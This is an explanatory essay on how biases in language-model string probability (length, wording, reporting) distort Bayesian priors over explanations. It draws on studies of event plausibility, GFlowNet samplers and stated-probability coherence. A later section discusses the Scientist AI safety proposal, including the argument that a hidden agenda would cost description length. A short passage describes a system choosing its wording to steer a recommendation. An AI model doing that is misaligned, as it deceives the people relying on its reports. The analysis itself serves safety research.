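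Nearly every model gave the odd sentence a higher probability after the helpful context than with no context in 92% to 100% of items. The helpful context raised the probability of the key word, "beak", more than the unhelpful context did in 90% to 99% of items, but it raised the probability of the whole sentence more in only 76% to 84%. Once "beak" had appeared, the models adjusted to it, and the rest of the sentence was sometimes easier to predict after the unhelpful context. A hypothesis string's probability includes every token, so when it is used as a prior, the other words can partly mask the effect of a word that makes the hypothesis implausible.

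Comparing the probability of one string in two contexts removes the effect of wording differences between strings, which domain-conditional PMI also tries to do. The comparison therefore tests how a model's probabilities change with evidence, not whether they were right before the evidence.

Kauf and colleagues also compared the key word's log-probabilities with people's judgments of whether each sentence made sense. For each item, they rescaled the human and model scores for the three conditions and measured how similar the patterns were, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.40 to 0.51 when both people and models had seen the context or neither had, and 0.30 to 0.40 when only one had. Direct prompts gave lower similarities, from −0.05 to 0.30. The averages across items followed the human pattern closely, but individual items matched only moderately.

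### Impossible events and related words

*Event knowledge in large language models* found that models distinguished plausible events from impossible ones better than from merely unlikely ones. The models also did much better than older methods based on word statistics, although the frequency of individual words still affected the models' scores.

One difficulty with these comparisons is that a plausible event is usually both possible and typical, and the words describing it tend to belong to the same topic. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated these properties by changing a single word. Their English sentences included "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …" with five different endings.

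| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| patient | Yes | No | Yes |
| guest | Yes | No | No |
| medication | No | No | Yes |
| stamp | No | No | No |

The study tested 35 base models from ten families, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin sentence pairs in each comparison. When one sentence in the pair was typical, as with "doctor", the models could generally tell it from the alternative. They did worse when the alternative was related to the topic, as with "medication", than when it was unrelated, as with "stamp". This was true in both languages.

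The results changed when neither event was typical. In the hardest comparison, the possible sentence had an unrelated word and the impossible one had a related word. For example, one pair described a parking ticket given to a car "by the explorer" and "by the brake". Every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Smaller models often did better than larger ones, even though scale had improved models' answers about the colours of bananas.

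The positive results hold despite this one, because Michaelov and colleagues chose the words to make relatedness misleading. Models did better in earlier tests that balanced relatedness. In one of those tests, a woman who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with leaves or with water. Leaves are unusual but would work, and water wouldn't. According to Michaelov and colleagues, a 2022 study by Jones and others found that GPT-3 gave the workable option a higher probability on average, while two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, did not do so consistently.

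A model used as a prior over explanations may have to compare a possible cause that is unrelated to the topic with an impossible cause that is related to it. "The pump was switched off by the accountant" describes something possible, while "the pump was switched off by the gasket" doesn't, because a gasket is only a seal. But "gasket" is more closely associated with pumps. Few writers would produce either sentence, so a model has to extrapolate from other text, in which words about pumps appear near each other. Relatedness is usually a good guide to causes, but it fails when the true cause comes from outside the usual topic. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), in its overview of plausibility research, similarly describes neural models as more accurate than earlier methods but still weak on novel or counterfactual scenarios.

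### From ordering pairs to comparing explanations

Accuracy on pairs depends only on which sentence scores higher. It would be 100% whether every plausible sentence scored 0.1 nats or 20 nats higher than its partner, but the odds would be about 1.1 to one in the first case and 500 million to one in the second. Using Bayes' rule requires the right odds, and pair accuracy provides almost no information about them.

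The explanations compared in an inference also aren't matched. "The fuse blew" and "a grain of sand got stuck under the valve" differ in length, vocabulary and topic, and the effects of these differences on probability don't cancel as they do in informative minimal pairs. So 95% accuracy on swapped nouns doesn't mean that string probability would rank explanations like these correctly 95% of the time.

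A model's agreement with people depends on what researchers asked them. For DTFit, people judged how common it was for an actor to win an award, which is a question about events. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) asked people to choose the sentence they were more likely to encounter "as either speech or written text". A model that agrees with those choices matches people's sense of what gets mentioned, whether or not it happens often. Neither dataset used by Kauf and colleagues was designed to compare dull, common events with rare, newsworthy ones, for which the two questions would have different answers.

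### Ellis's learned prior

Ellis tested string probability on actual hypotheses rather than sentences about events. The human judgments in the Number Game were ratings from 1 to 7 by eight people. The raw prior was CodeGen's string probability for each description, after a short introduction that identified it as a number concept. The learned prior had a different form:

p(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C)).

Here φ(C) is a list of 384 numbers that a pretrained sentence encoder uses to represent the description C, and θ is a list of 384 weights. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the log prior, up to a constant. Ellis adjusted the weights to bring the model's predictions about test numbers as close as possible to people's ratings. People did not have to say which concept they had in mind.

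This prior depends on how the encoder represents a sentence, so it isn't a string probability. Extra words don't automatically lower it, as they would a product over tokens, and two wordings get similar priors if the encoder represents them similarly. Its better fit to the human ratings shows that a useful prior over sentences is possible, but not that a language model's score for the text already provides one.

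The difference mattered more in a second task with logical concepts. People saw batches of one to five shapes that varied in size, colour and form, guessed which were "wudsy", and then learned the answers. The data covered 112 concepts and 1,596 participants, and Ellis used the first 15 batches for each concept. GPT-4 proposed rules in English, a program checked them against the shapes, and the model weighted each rule by its prior and likelihood. With the learned prior and 100 proposals per batch, the model explained 81% of the variance in people's responses. It fitted the responses much better than GPT-4 did when asked directly whether a shape belonged to the concept.

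Ellis found learning the prior "very important" for this task, whereas the raw prior had given a decent fit in the Number Game. Ellis suggests this is because complex rules can take many forms and the raw prior was "highly sensitive to syntax". For example, "If it is large, then it must be yellow" and "small, medium or yellow" pick out the same shapes, but their string probabilities may be very different. Minimal pairs are designed to remove this effect of wording, which made inference less accurate here.

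Ellis got the 81% figure by fitting the prior to one group's responses and testing it on another group that had learned the same concepts from different examples, so the figure doesn't show how well the prior works on new concepts. A harder test used two new concepts and 16 new participants. The model correctly predicted that people would learn "shapes with the majority color" after two batches, but it predicted six batches for "shapes with the least common color", which people learned in three. These results are encouraging, but two concepts are a small sample.

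It is also unclear how much the raw prior contributed to the decent fit in the Number Game, because Ellis's comparisons don't include a uniform prior, which would weight every proposed concept equally. Equal weights might have worked fairly well too, since a language model proposed the concepts after seeing the examples and may have proposed few absurd ones. The closest comparison, a method called Latent Language, uses no prior, but it also keeps only the concept that fits the examples best instead of averaging over concepts, so the comparison can't isolate the prior's effect.

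The results also don't show that the raw prior had the right scale, because Ellis fitted a temperature T to the human data, raising each product of prior and likelihood to the power 1/T before normalization. With T = 3, a difference of 13.8 nats between two wordings would count as only 4.6. A prior that greatly exaggerates the differences between hypotheses can therefore still fit people's judgments well. CodeGen is also a small model trained on source code, so a larger model might do better.

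Neither Ellis nor the studies of events compared string probabilities with expert ratings of explanations, causal claims or scientific hypotheses. COPA, the test of causes and effects used by Holtzman and colleagues, comes closer to explanations, and the largest GPT-3 model did well on it when scored by raw string probability. But a test author wrote both options for each question and made one clearly better. Choosing between them is much easier than assigning probabilities to a dozen serious explanations for a pump failure.

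### A test that would separate the influences

A better test would start with hypotheses whose plausibility is known from a source other than text. For pumps, the source could be an inspection programme that established the cause of every stoppage, including those nobody would normally write about. Ratings by mechanics would be a weaker substitute, because mechanics also hear more about dramatic failures than dull ones.

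Suppose a researcher picks 40 causes, half common and half rare. Within each half, ten causes have many ordinary wordings and ten have few, which the researcher could check by asking 50 people to describe each cause in their own words and seeing how widely the answers vary. The researcher then writes four hypothesis strings for each cause, one for each combination of length (short or long) and vocabulary (common or rare words), and scores all 160 strings after the same prompt.

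Crossing the factors in this way lets the researcher estimate how much of the variance in the log-probabilities each one explains. Length and the number of paraphrases are the hardest to separate, because a longer sentence has more places where the wording can change. Using fixed phrases, such as official part names, in the long versions would reduce this problem. The researcher should also count how often web text mentions each cause and choose causes for which this count doesn't simply follow the failure rate. Otherwise, a score that tracked mentions would appear to track plausibility.

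The next table shows what such a test might find if the score fully reflects a tenfold difference in plausibility. The other differences come from earlier examples: the two wordings of the fuse hypothesis, "blew" against "ruptured", and one wording against ten equally common ones. For simplicity, the table assumes that nothing else affects the score. A factor with two equally common levels that differ by d nats then contributes d²/4 to the variance.

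| Factor | Difference between levels (nats) | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Length | 13.8 | 85.7 |
| Word frequency | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Number of paraphrases | 2.3 | 2.4 |

This score would rank the more plausible cause higher in every matched pair, because the other three factors would cancel. If we compared a random string for a common cause with a random string for a rare one, the string for the common cause would score higher only 61% of the time, counting ties as half. So a prior can be perfectly accurate on minimal pairs and still be only slightly better than guessing when the explanations aren't matched.

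Each factor's share of the variance depends on how widely the factor varies. If the common causes were 1,000 times as frequent as the rare ones, plausibility would explain 18% of the variance instead of 2.4% for the same model. The researcher should also estimate the slope, which is how many nats the score rises for each nat of increase in the log of a cause's real frequency. With a slope of 1, the score gives the right odds once the other influences are removed. With a slope of 0.5, real odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1.

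A slope near 1 with no effect from length, word frequency or paraphrasing would justify using raw string probability as a prior. If the slope were near 1 but the other effects were large and regular, the researcher could estimate and subtract them. If the slope were near zero, no correction for wording could turn the score into a useful prior, because the score would contain almost no information about plausibility.

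## What these biases do to a posterior over explanations

Enough evidence can outweigh a bad prior, but when the prior is string probability, the evidence needed can be far more than anyone has.

### Explanations as hidden variables

Hu and colleagues (2023) use string probability directly in Bayes' rule. Given a text X and a text Y that follows from it, they look for an unobserved text Z, the latent variable, that links the two. In one of their examples, X is "The cat was hungry", Y is "Now the cat is sleepy, not hungry", and Z is "She ate a mouse".

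One language model supplies all the probabilities. The probability of Z after X is the prior, and the probability of Y after X and Z together is the likelihood. For a fixed X, their product is proportional to the probability of the whole text XZY, so the posterior is

p(Z|X, Y) = p(XZY) / Σ p(XZ′Y),

where the sum covers every possible string Z′.

Although p(XZY) is easy to calculate for a given Z, drawing a Z from the posterior is hard because a language model writes from left to right and must generate Z before it reaches Y. A model given only the text about the hungry cat might write "She cried at the door", which makes a next sentence about a sleepy, well-fed cat unlikely.

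Searching for good explanations from scratch each time is slow, so Hu and colleagues use amortized inference. They train a second model, the sampler, on many examples, and it can then write explanations for new cases without a search. The inference is called amortized because the computation used in training is spread over all the later uses.

### Training the sampler

The sampler starts as a copy of the language model. It is trained as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward. Here the objects are strings and the reward is p(XZY), so an explanation with twice the reward should appear twice as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximizes reward, and usually settles on a few high-scoring strings.

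The training objective compares the places where a string could end. Suppose the sampler has written "the fuse blew" and can either stop there or add "when water got in" and then stop. If the short string has three times the reward of the long one, the sampler's probability of stopping immediately should be three times its probability of adding exactly those words and then stopping. For each pair of possible endings, the penalty is the squared logarithm of the factor by which the sampler's ratio differs from the correct one, and the objective adds up these penalties. When the total is zero for all strings, the sampler's probabilities are proportional to the rewards. Because the objective uses only ratios, training doesn't require the sum of rewards over all strings.

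Hu and colleagues first demonstrated the method on random numbers. When they asked a language model for a whole number drawn uniformly between 0 and 100, it produced some numbers far more often than others. Reinforcement learning with an equal reward for every valid number trained the model to give valid numbers, but their distribution remained highly uneven. GFlowNet training made the distribution almost uniform. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, a measure of mismatch that is zero for a perfect match, fell from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

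### Film reviews and sums

In a more realistic test, a version of GPT-J with 6 billion parameters had to classify sentences about films as objective or subjective. X was the sentence, Y the label, and Z a short reason for the label. The sampler wrote ten reasons for each new sentence, the language model gave a label after each one, and the majority label was the final answer. Without any examples, the model was right 51.7% of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy with different numbers of labelled training examples.

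| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the labels | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet sampler | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet sampler, then fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |

The sampler helped most when labels were scarce. With 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than the sampler alone.

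The arithmetic test used sums and differences such as 6 − 0 − 4 − 8. The model could call a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time, so the model had to write out a chain of steps as its Z. Training used 1,000 problems with answers and 50 with complete chains, all with three or four numbers.

| Method | 3 numbers (%) | 4 numbers (%) | 5 numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
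| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet sampler | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

These large gains are in answer accuracy, and a poor explanation can still lead to a right answer. For sentences labelled subjective, the sampler's most common reason was that the review was "about a movie review", which it gave 26% of the time, compared with 7% for sentences labelled objective. The reasons also had at most five tokens, so length could do little to distort the choice between them.

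Hu and colleagues state that their method improves inference but not the language model's knowledge, and therefore doesn't address hallucination or poor calibration. It doesn't correct the prior either, so if the language model assigns high probability to wrong explanations, better inference will find those explanations more reliably.

### A perfect sampler keeps the bias

Once training has succeeded completely, the sampler's odds between two explanations are

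q(Z₁) / q(Z₂) = [p(Z₁|X) / p(Z₂|X)] × [p(Y|X, Z₁) / p(Y|X, Z₂)].

Any effect of length, word choice or reporting bias on the prior is in the first bracket, and it passes unchanged into the sampler's output. The random numbers were evenly distributed because every number had the same reward, so the correct target did not depend on the model's biases. When the reward is p(XZY), those biases are part of the target, and a sampler that departs from them is penalized.

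The arithmetic experiment shows how bad such a target can be. Reinforcement learning found strings that had high rewards but were useless as calculations. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it copied out the expression, which had a log reward of −2.39, compared with −11.72 for the correct chain of steps. For 1 − 9 + 8, the useless string "1 - 9 - 8" had a log reward of −13.17, compared with −27.75 for the correct chain. A sampler that drew strings exactly in proportion to their rewards would produce the useless string about 11,000 times for each correct chain in the first problem, and about two million times in the second.

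Yet the GFlowNet sampler wrote the correct chain in both cases. Hu and colleagues say it succeeds because it matches the whole distribution instead of collapsing onto one peak. The rewards don't fit this explanation well, since they put almost all of the distribution in the wrong place. The 50 complete chains probably account for much of the success, because training kept them in a store of examples and returned to them repeatedly. Without them, accuracy on three-number problems fell from 95.2% to 22.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute that drop to the difficulty of finding good chains unaided, which may also be part of the reason. They had already tried to improve the rewards by calculating them with three worked examples in front of each problem.

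In *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025) applied the method to questions about images and met a similar problem. Without constraints, their sampler drifted into meaningless text that the model gave a high likelihood. They solved this by comparing each sampled explanation with a reference explanation from a stronger model and discarding those that scored too low, with a more lenient standard early in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model then scored 68.4% on a test of mathematical problems with pictures, up from 63.7% for the model they started with. The gain depended on keeping the sampler near another model's explanations, so it isn't evidence that the original posterior was sound. Sun and colleagues also say their work doesn't address hallucination.

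Researchers have since used GFlowNet training for mathematics, puzzles and the search for prompts that elicit unwanted outputs from models, according to the overview in *GFlowPO* (2026). *GFlowRL* (2026) describes the target as a distribution anchored to a reference model. Anchoring preserves variety, but it also preserves any biases in the reference model that are unrelated to truth.

### How much evidence a length penalty costs

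Suppose two explanations are equally plausible, but one takes 12 more tokens to state. If each extra token lowers the log probability by 2.5 nats, the longer explanation has a log prior 30 nats lower. The 2.5 is illustrative, but it is close to the 2.3 nats per extra token that separated the two wordings of the fuse hypothesis.

Suppose each independent observation favours the longer explanation by 10 to 1, or 2.3 nats. Thirteen observations add up to 29.9 nats, just short of the gap, so it takes 14 to put the longer explanation ahead.

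| Observations | Odds with equal priors | Odds with string probability as the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | even | 11 trillion to 1 for the shorter |
| 1 | 10 to 1 for the longer | 1 trillion to 1 for the shorter |
| 13 | 10 trillion to 1 for the longer | 1.07 to 1 for the shorter |
| 14 | 100 trillion to 1 for the longer | 9 to 1 for the longer |

With equal priors, one observation would make the longer explanation the clear favourite. The string prior raises that to 14, and few real investigations have that many independent observations of that strength. The gap between the priors depends heavily on which words the longer explanation adds. Twelve predictable tokens at 0.5 nats each would lower its log prior by only 6 nats, which three observations would overcome.

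Sharpening the distribution widens the gap. In some experiments, Hu and colleagues apply a temperature to the reward in the same way as Ellis. A temperature of 0.5 squares the reward, which doubles every difference between log rewards. In their sentence-continuation experiment, the reward was just the string probability of a sentence after a prompt, so a temperature below 1 sharpened only the prior. Sharpening only the prior in the 12-token example with T = 0.5 widens the gap to 60 nats, which takes 27 observations to overcome.

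In the arithmetic experiment, the temperature fell to 0.5 during training and applied to the whole reward, including the likelihood. This doubles both the prior gap and the weight of the evidence, so 14 observations would still reverse the ranking. But it makes the lower-ranked explanation much rarer in samples. After ten observations, the longer explanation is 7 nats behind the shorter one. An unsharpened sampler would write the longer one about once for every thousand times it wrote the shorter one, compared with about once for every million at T = 0.5.

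### When the bias matters and when it decides the result

Strong evidence can make the bias irrelevant, as in the last row of the table. Much less evidence can be enough if the researcher states both explanations in about the same number of equally ordinary words, because this removes most of the 30-nat gap beforehand. Grouping samples by meaning also helps. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) does something similar with programs. Its prior is a language model's distribution over source code, but it measures uncertainty over equivalence classes of programs, so two equivalent programs don't count as rival hypotheses.

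The bias also does less harm when the aim is prediction and every serious explanation leads to the same prediction. In the film-review experiment, the ten votes give the same label whether the sampler writes that a review is "about a factual event" or "describing a factual event".

Reporting only the most frequent explanation makes a large difference. The table shows five of the sampler's most common reasons for objective reviews, and all five mention facts.

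| Reason: "This review is …" | Share of samples (%) |
|---|---|
| about a factual event | 11.5 |
| describing a factual event | 10.2 |
| based on a factual statement | 9.5 |
| based on facts | 5.6 |
| about a factual statement | 4.6 |

The top string has a share of 11.5%, but the five together have 41.4%. A rival idea with a single stock phrase and a share of 12% would rank first among the strings, even though it is far less probable than the idea the five strings express.

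Picking a single explanation is common in practice. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) samples several explanations, scores them with a length-normalized measure, and takes the answer paired with the highest-scoring one. It calls this "MAP-style" selection, after the maximum a posteriori estimate, which is the single most probable hypothesis. Sun and colleagues also normalize by length when they choose an answer. As printed, their formula divides the probability, rather than its logarithm, by the number of tokens. This slightly increases the penalty on long strings, because a 20-token string loses another factor of two against a 10-token string.

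Explanations that differ in detail are especially hard to compare. Suppose one candidate is "the fuse blew" and the other is "the motor seized because its bearing ran dry". The second also makes a claim about the bearing, so its prior should be somewhat lower. But a reader who only wants to know whether to check the fuse or the motor will see the motor given a lower probability because its fault was described in more detail. When the evidence is weak, such as a silent start button that shifts the odds by three to one, that difference in detail can determine which explanation ranks first.

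### A decision that depends on the wording

Consider a manager who has heard the silent start button and must choose what to do. Replacing the fuse and restarting the pump costs £10, but if the motor has seized, the restart will burn it out and cost another £2,000. Having the motor dismantled and inspected before any restart costs £300, whichever fault is present. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of the two faults has occurred. The expected cost of restarting is then

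£10 + £2,000 × P(motor seized),

and restarting is cheaper only if the probability of a seized motor is below 0.145.

The next table applies this rule to four priors, each with the same three-to-one evidence for the fuse. The two string priors compare the given fuse wording with "the motor seized". The third uses mention probabilities, as if one could add up the probabilities of every wording of each fault. The fourth assumes that fuses really blow six times as often as motors seize.

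| Prior | Odds after the test | P(motor seized) | Expected cost of restarting | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the fuse blew" | 9 to 1 for the fuse | 0.10 | £210 | Restart |
| "the fuse ruptured" | 11 to 1 for the motor | 0.92 | £1,845 | Dismantle |
| All wordings | 4.5 to 1 for the fuse | 0.18 | £374 | Dismantle |
| Real failure rates | 18 to 1 for the fuse | 0.05 | £115 | Restart |

Changing "blew" to "ruptured" reverses the recommendation, although the pump, the evidence and the costs are the same. The manager may never see the wording, since a report might list only "electrical" and "mechanical" with a probability next to each.

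Removing the effect of wording doesn't guarantee the right decision either. Dismantling the motor still comes out as the best action after adding up all the wordings, because the mechanics in this example are four times as likely to write up a seized motor as a blown fuse. Using "The fuse blew" leads to the right action only because that wording happens to be common, which offsets part of the reporting bias.

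### An honest report of a misleading number

Suppose a program uses the string "the fuse ruptured", calculates its posterior without error, and prints 0.92 for a seized motor. The program has reported its posterior correctly, but the manager will read the number as a 92% chance that the motor has seized, which is badly wrong if the real figure is 5%.

The program hasn't lied. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, normally in order to deceive, and the program reported exactly the number it had calculated. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that estimates probabilities without pursuing goals. By their definition, an honest system's answers depend on its prior, its data and the kind of model it is, and never on the effects of those answers. They say explicitly that such a system can be mistaken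 because of a bad prior.

This is a reasonable definition, since no one can promise to be right. But it means a test for lying won't detect the problem. An auditor who could read the program's internal probabilities would find that they matched its reports. Checking the program's calibration would reveal the error, but this requires many similar cases with known causes.

The people around the system can mislead even when the system doesn't. A dealer who hopes to sell new motors could supply the wording "the fuse ruptured" and leave everything else alone. Every number the program printed would still be its true posterior. The dealer has deceived the manager if he chose the wording for its effect, whereas a clerk who chose it without thinking has deceived nobody, though the manager still pays for the same unnecessary inspection. If the system instead picked the wording to produce a particular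 recommendation, its answer would depend on the answer's consequences, which Bengio and colleagues' definition rules out.

Someone who knows what the number measures but calls it "the probability that the motor seized" also misleads the reader, even though the arithmetic is right. Calling it the posterior under a string-probability prior would be accurate, but few managers would know how to use that description.

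Asking a model to state a probability directly avoids scoring the string, but the answer can still depend on how someone sets up the question. *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether current models' judgments obey the law of total probability. Under this law, if an event could happen in any of several mutually exclusive cases that cover every possibility, its probability must equal the average of its probabilities in those cases, weighted by how likely each case is. If a model breaks this rule, its answer depends on how someone divides the question into cases. The paper cites earlier findings that models break simpler rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to one.

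### The prior in the Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a safer kind of AI centered on inference over explanations. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Its world model would generate theories with probabilities given by a Bayesian posterior, and another part would use those theories to answer questions. They name GFlowNet training as one way to approximate the posterior and compare part of their plan to Hu and colleagues' sampler.

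The paper's prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to express a theory "in some chosen language". Each extra bit halves the prior, so 10 extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. The paper doesn't define this prior as a language model's probability of the theory's text.

If the designers chose English as the language and counted bits with a code built from a language model, the prior would be the string probability, and the 30-nat gap between the two explanations would be a gap of 43 bits. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open, along with whether the Bayesian approach depends too much on the choice of theories.

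One of their safety arguments relies on description length. A theory might fit the data and also contain a hidden agenda, but they argue that the agenda would need extra bits and so lower the theory's prior. They add that the agenda would probably also make the theory's predictions worse, and that the question needs more research. How much the agenda lowers the prior depends on the description language. The penalty would be much smaller in a language with short expressions for plans and goals, such as "sabotage", than in one where they must be spelled out.

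Bengio and colleagues try to separate wording from truth by having the system calculate the probabilities of events rather than of descriptions of events. For a chain of arguments, it would multiply the probabilities that each statement is true given that the earlier ones are true, rather than the probabilities of the next words. They also distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the system can treat the truth of X as only one possible reason someone wrote it. In principle, this addresses both word choice and reporting bias. But it doesn't determine the prior over theories, which still depends on their length in the chosen language.

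The short-term version is closer to the methods that use string probability. Bengio and colleagues would fine-tune existing language models to produce short explanations that reduce uncertainty about a statement. As an important part of this plan, they would teach a model to turn a sequence of words into a probability distribution over logical statements. Otherwise, the probability that a statement is true would still depend on the probability of its wording.

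More computing power wouldn't correct a poor prior. Bengio and colleagues point out that the system gives exactly the intended posterior when the training penalty reaches zero, and that more computation brings it closer to that point. Reaching that point removes approximation errors, but if the intended posterior favours short descriptions for no good reason, a system with unlimited computing power will favour them too.

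The choice of prior also affects the protection that averaging over theories is supposed to provide. Bengio and colleagues describe two equally good explanations of the data, only one of which predicts that an action will be harmful. A system that averages over both will report a substantial risk, whereas a system that picks one might report none. But if the explanation that predicts harm is 12 tokens longer and the prior penalizes each extra token by 2.5 nats, its weight in the average is about one in 11 trillion. The averaging system would then report almost no risk and approve the action.

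## Ways to build a prior that depends less on wording

Several methods avoid multiplying together the probabilities of an explanation's own words, though most of them introduce other errors.

### Scoring "true" instead of the hypothesis

The smallest change is to put the hypothesis in the prompt and score a fixed answer. A researcher could write "A pump has stopped. Is the following statement true or false? The fuse blew. Answer:" and look up the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next token. Other tokens get some probability too, so the score is a share of the two:

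score = P("True"|prompt) / [P("True"|prompt) + P("False"|prompt)].

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) popularized this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, and researchers usually call the score P(True). *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) describes their prompt as giving a question and a proposed answer, then asking whether the answer is correct. According to *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), they showed that a model's probabilities can be a useful sign of confidence when the question has a suitable true/false or multiple-choice format.

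The method asks a separate question about each hypothesis and compares only the probabilities of "True" and "False" as answers. Changing "the fuse blew" to "the fuse in the pump's electrical circuit blew" adds six tokens to the prompt, but the method never multiplies by their probabilities, so the 13.8-nat difference between the two wordings drops out. So do the penalty for rare words and the competition between paraphrases. Wording can still affect the score, but only by changing the model's answer.

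The method doesn't remove errors that the model has learned from text. If most manuals wrongly give a blown fuse as the cause, the model may well answer "True" to "the fuse blew". The scores of rival hypotheses also need not add up to 1, because the model answers each question separately. It could give 0.9 to both "the fuse blew" and "the fuse did not blow".

Recent results with this score are mixed at best. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested it on scientific questions, using 57,500 prompts in all. Many models gave scores near 1 and rarely used the middle of the scale, and the scores had no meaningful correlation with whether the answers were right. A prior made from such scores would carry almost no information. If ten rival explanations each get 0.99, dividing by the total gives each a probability of one tenth, the same as a uniform prior chosen without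 any knowledge of pumps.

One cause is that models tend to affirm whatever answer the prompt shows them. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* corrects for this by also scoring some alternative answers, called distractors, and computing

normalized score of a = exp(P(True) of a / τ) / Σ exp(P(True) of x / τ),

where the sum covers a and the distractors, and τ is a temperature chosen for each model. If the model affirms everything equally, every answer gets an equal share. The formula was meant as a training signal for confidence, and the odds it gives depend heavily on τ. Two answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 have odds of 20 to one if τ is 0.1 but only 1.3 to one if τ is 1. A researcher who wanted a prior would need some other reason to choose between them.

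### Answer-word bias and framing

A model may also prefer one answer word regardless of the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards "no", whatever "no" meant in the question. With Mistral-Small-24B, a yes-or-no phrasing produced 181% more correct negative answers than a neutral phrasing, but also 49% more wrong ones. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no". The bias persists in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models.

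Even a bias that is the same for every hypothesis distorts the odds between them. Suppose exactly one of two faults has occurred, and an unbiased model would assign a probability of 0.75 to a fuse fault and 0.25 to a motor fault. For both statements, a bias towards "true" might multiply the odds of "true" against "false" by ten, and a bias towards "false" might divide them by ten.

| Model | Score for the fuse | Score for the motor | Odds between the scores |
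|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |
| Leans towards "true" | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Leans towards "false" | 0.23 | 0.03 | 7.2 to 1 |

Multiplying the odds of "true" by the same factor for both statements, until the two probabilities add up to 1, corrects the bias and recovers 0.75 and 0.25 exactly. This works only if the list of hypotheses is complete, no two of them can both be true, and the bias is the same for each. Dividing the two scores by their total doesn't correct the bias, because it leaves their ratio unchanged.

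*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* notes that calibration can often remove such a bias. Contextual calibration did harm when it gave all explanations the same prior probability. Calibrating the words "true" and "false" this way shifts the log-odds of every hypothesis by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

If the answers are the letters A and B, the model may prefer one letter. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* therefore randomizes which letter means "true". It also swaps the letters while keeping the statement fixed and measures how much the probability of "true" changes, which shows how much of a score comes from the label.

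Framing is harder to correct because it can affect one hypothesis and not another. "The chief engineer says the fuse blew" adds a cue to "the fuse blew" that may or may not be evidence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added cues such as an authority's opinion or a majority's to the prompts of models that judge responses. For four kinds of cue, the median model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of the prompts. Checking only the verdicts would miss these shifts, which matter because Bayes' rule uses the probability. A move from 0.05 to 0.15 more than triples the odds, about as much as the silent start button does.

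Translations would make a good test of whether the true/false score ignores wording, because a score that depended only on the claim would be the same in every language. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) contains true and false statements on six topics in eight languages, with an average of 6,085 statements per language and a matching translation of every statement.

### Asking for a probability

Another method is to ask the model for a number, as in "How probable is it that the fuse blew? Reply with one number between 0 and 1." This works even when token probabilities are unavailable, and it lets the model reason before answering. Like the true/false method, it takes the hypothesis out of the scored text. However, it depends on the model's ability to answer such questions. With the 7-billion-parameter models that Kauf and colleagues tested, string probabilities were generally more reliable than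 direct questions.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether stated probabilities obey the axioms. It used questions about future events, with ten scenarios for each of three rules: two wordings of one event should get the same probability, the probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1, and a narrower event should never be more probable than a broader one. The table shows three violations by Gemini-2.5-Pro when each question had its own chat.

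| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | A death toll in four figures: 10% |
| Negation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
| Narrower event | Nvidia's share price closes below $150 on some day in 2026: 80% | Below $140: 90% |

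A gambler could exploit any of these inconsistencies. Someone who treats 35% and 88% as fair prices for $1 bets would pay $1.23 for a pair that always returns $1. Philosophers call this guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and it is possible whenever the stated probabilities break the axioms of probability.

In separate chats, the three models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions were in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no set of beliefs that persists across chats.

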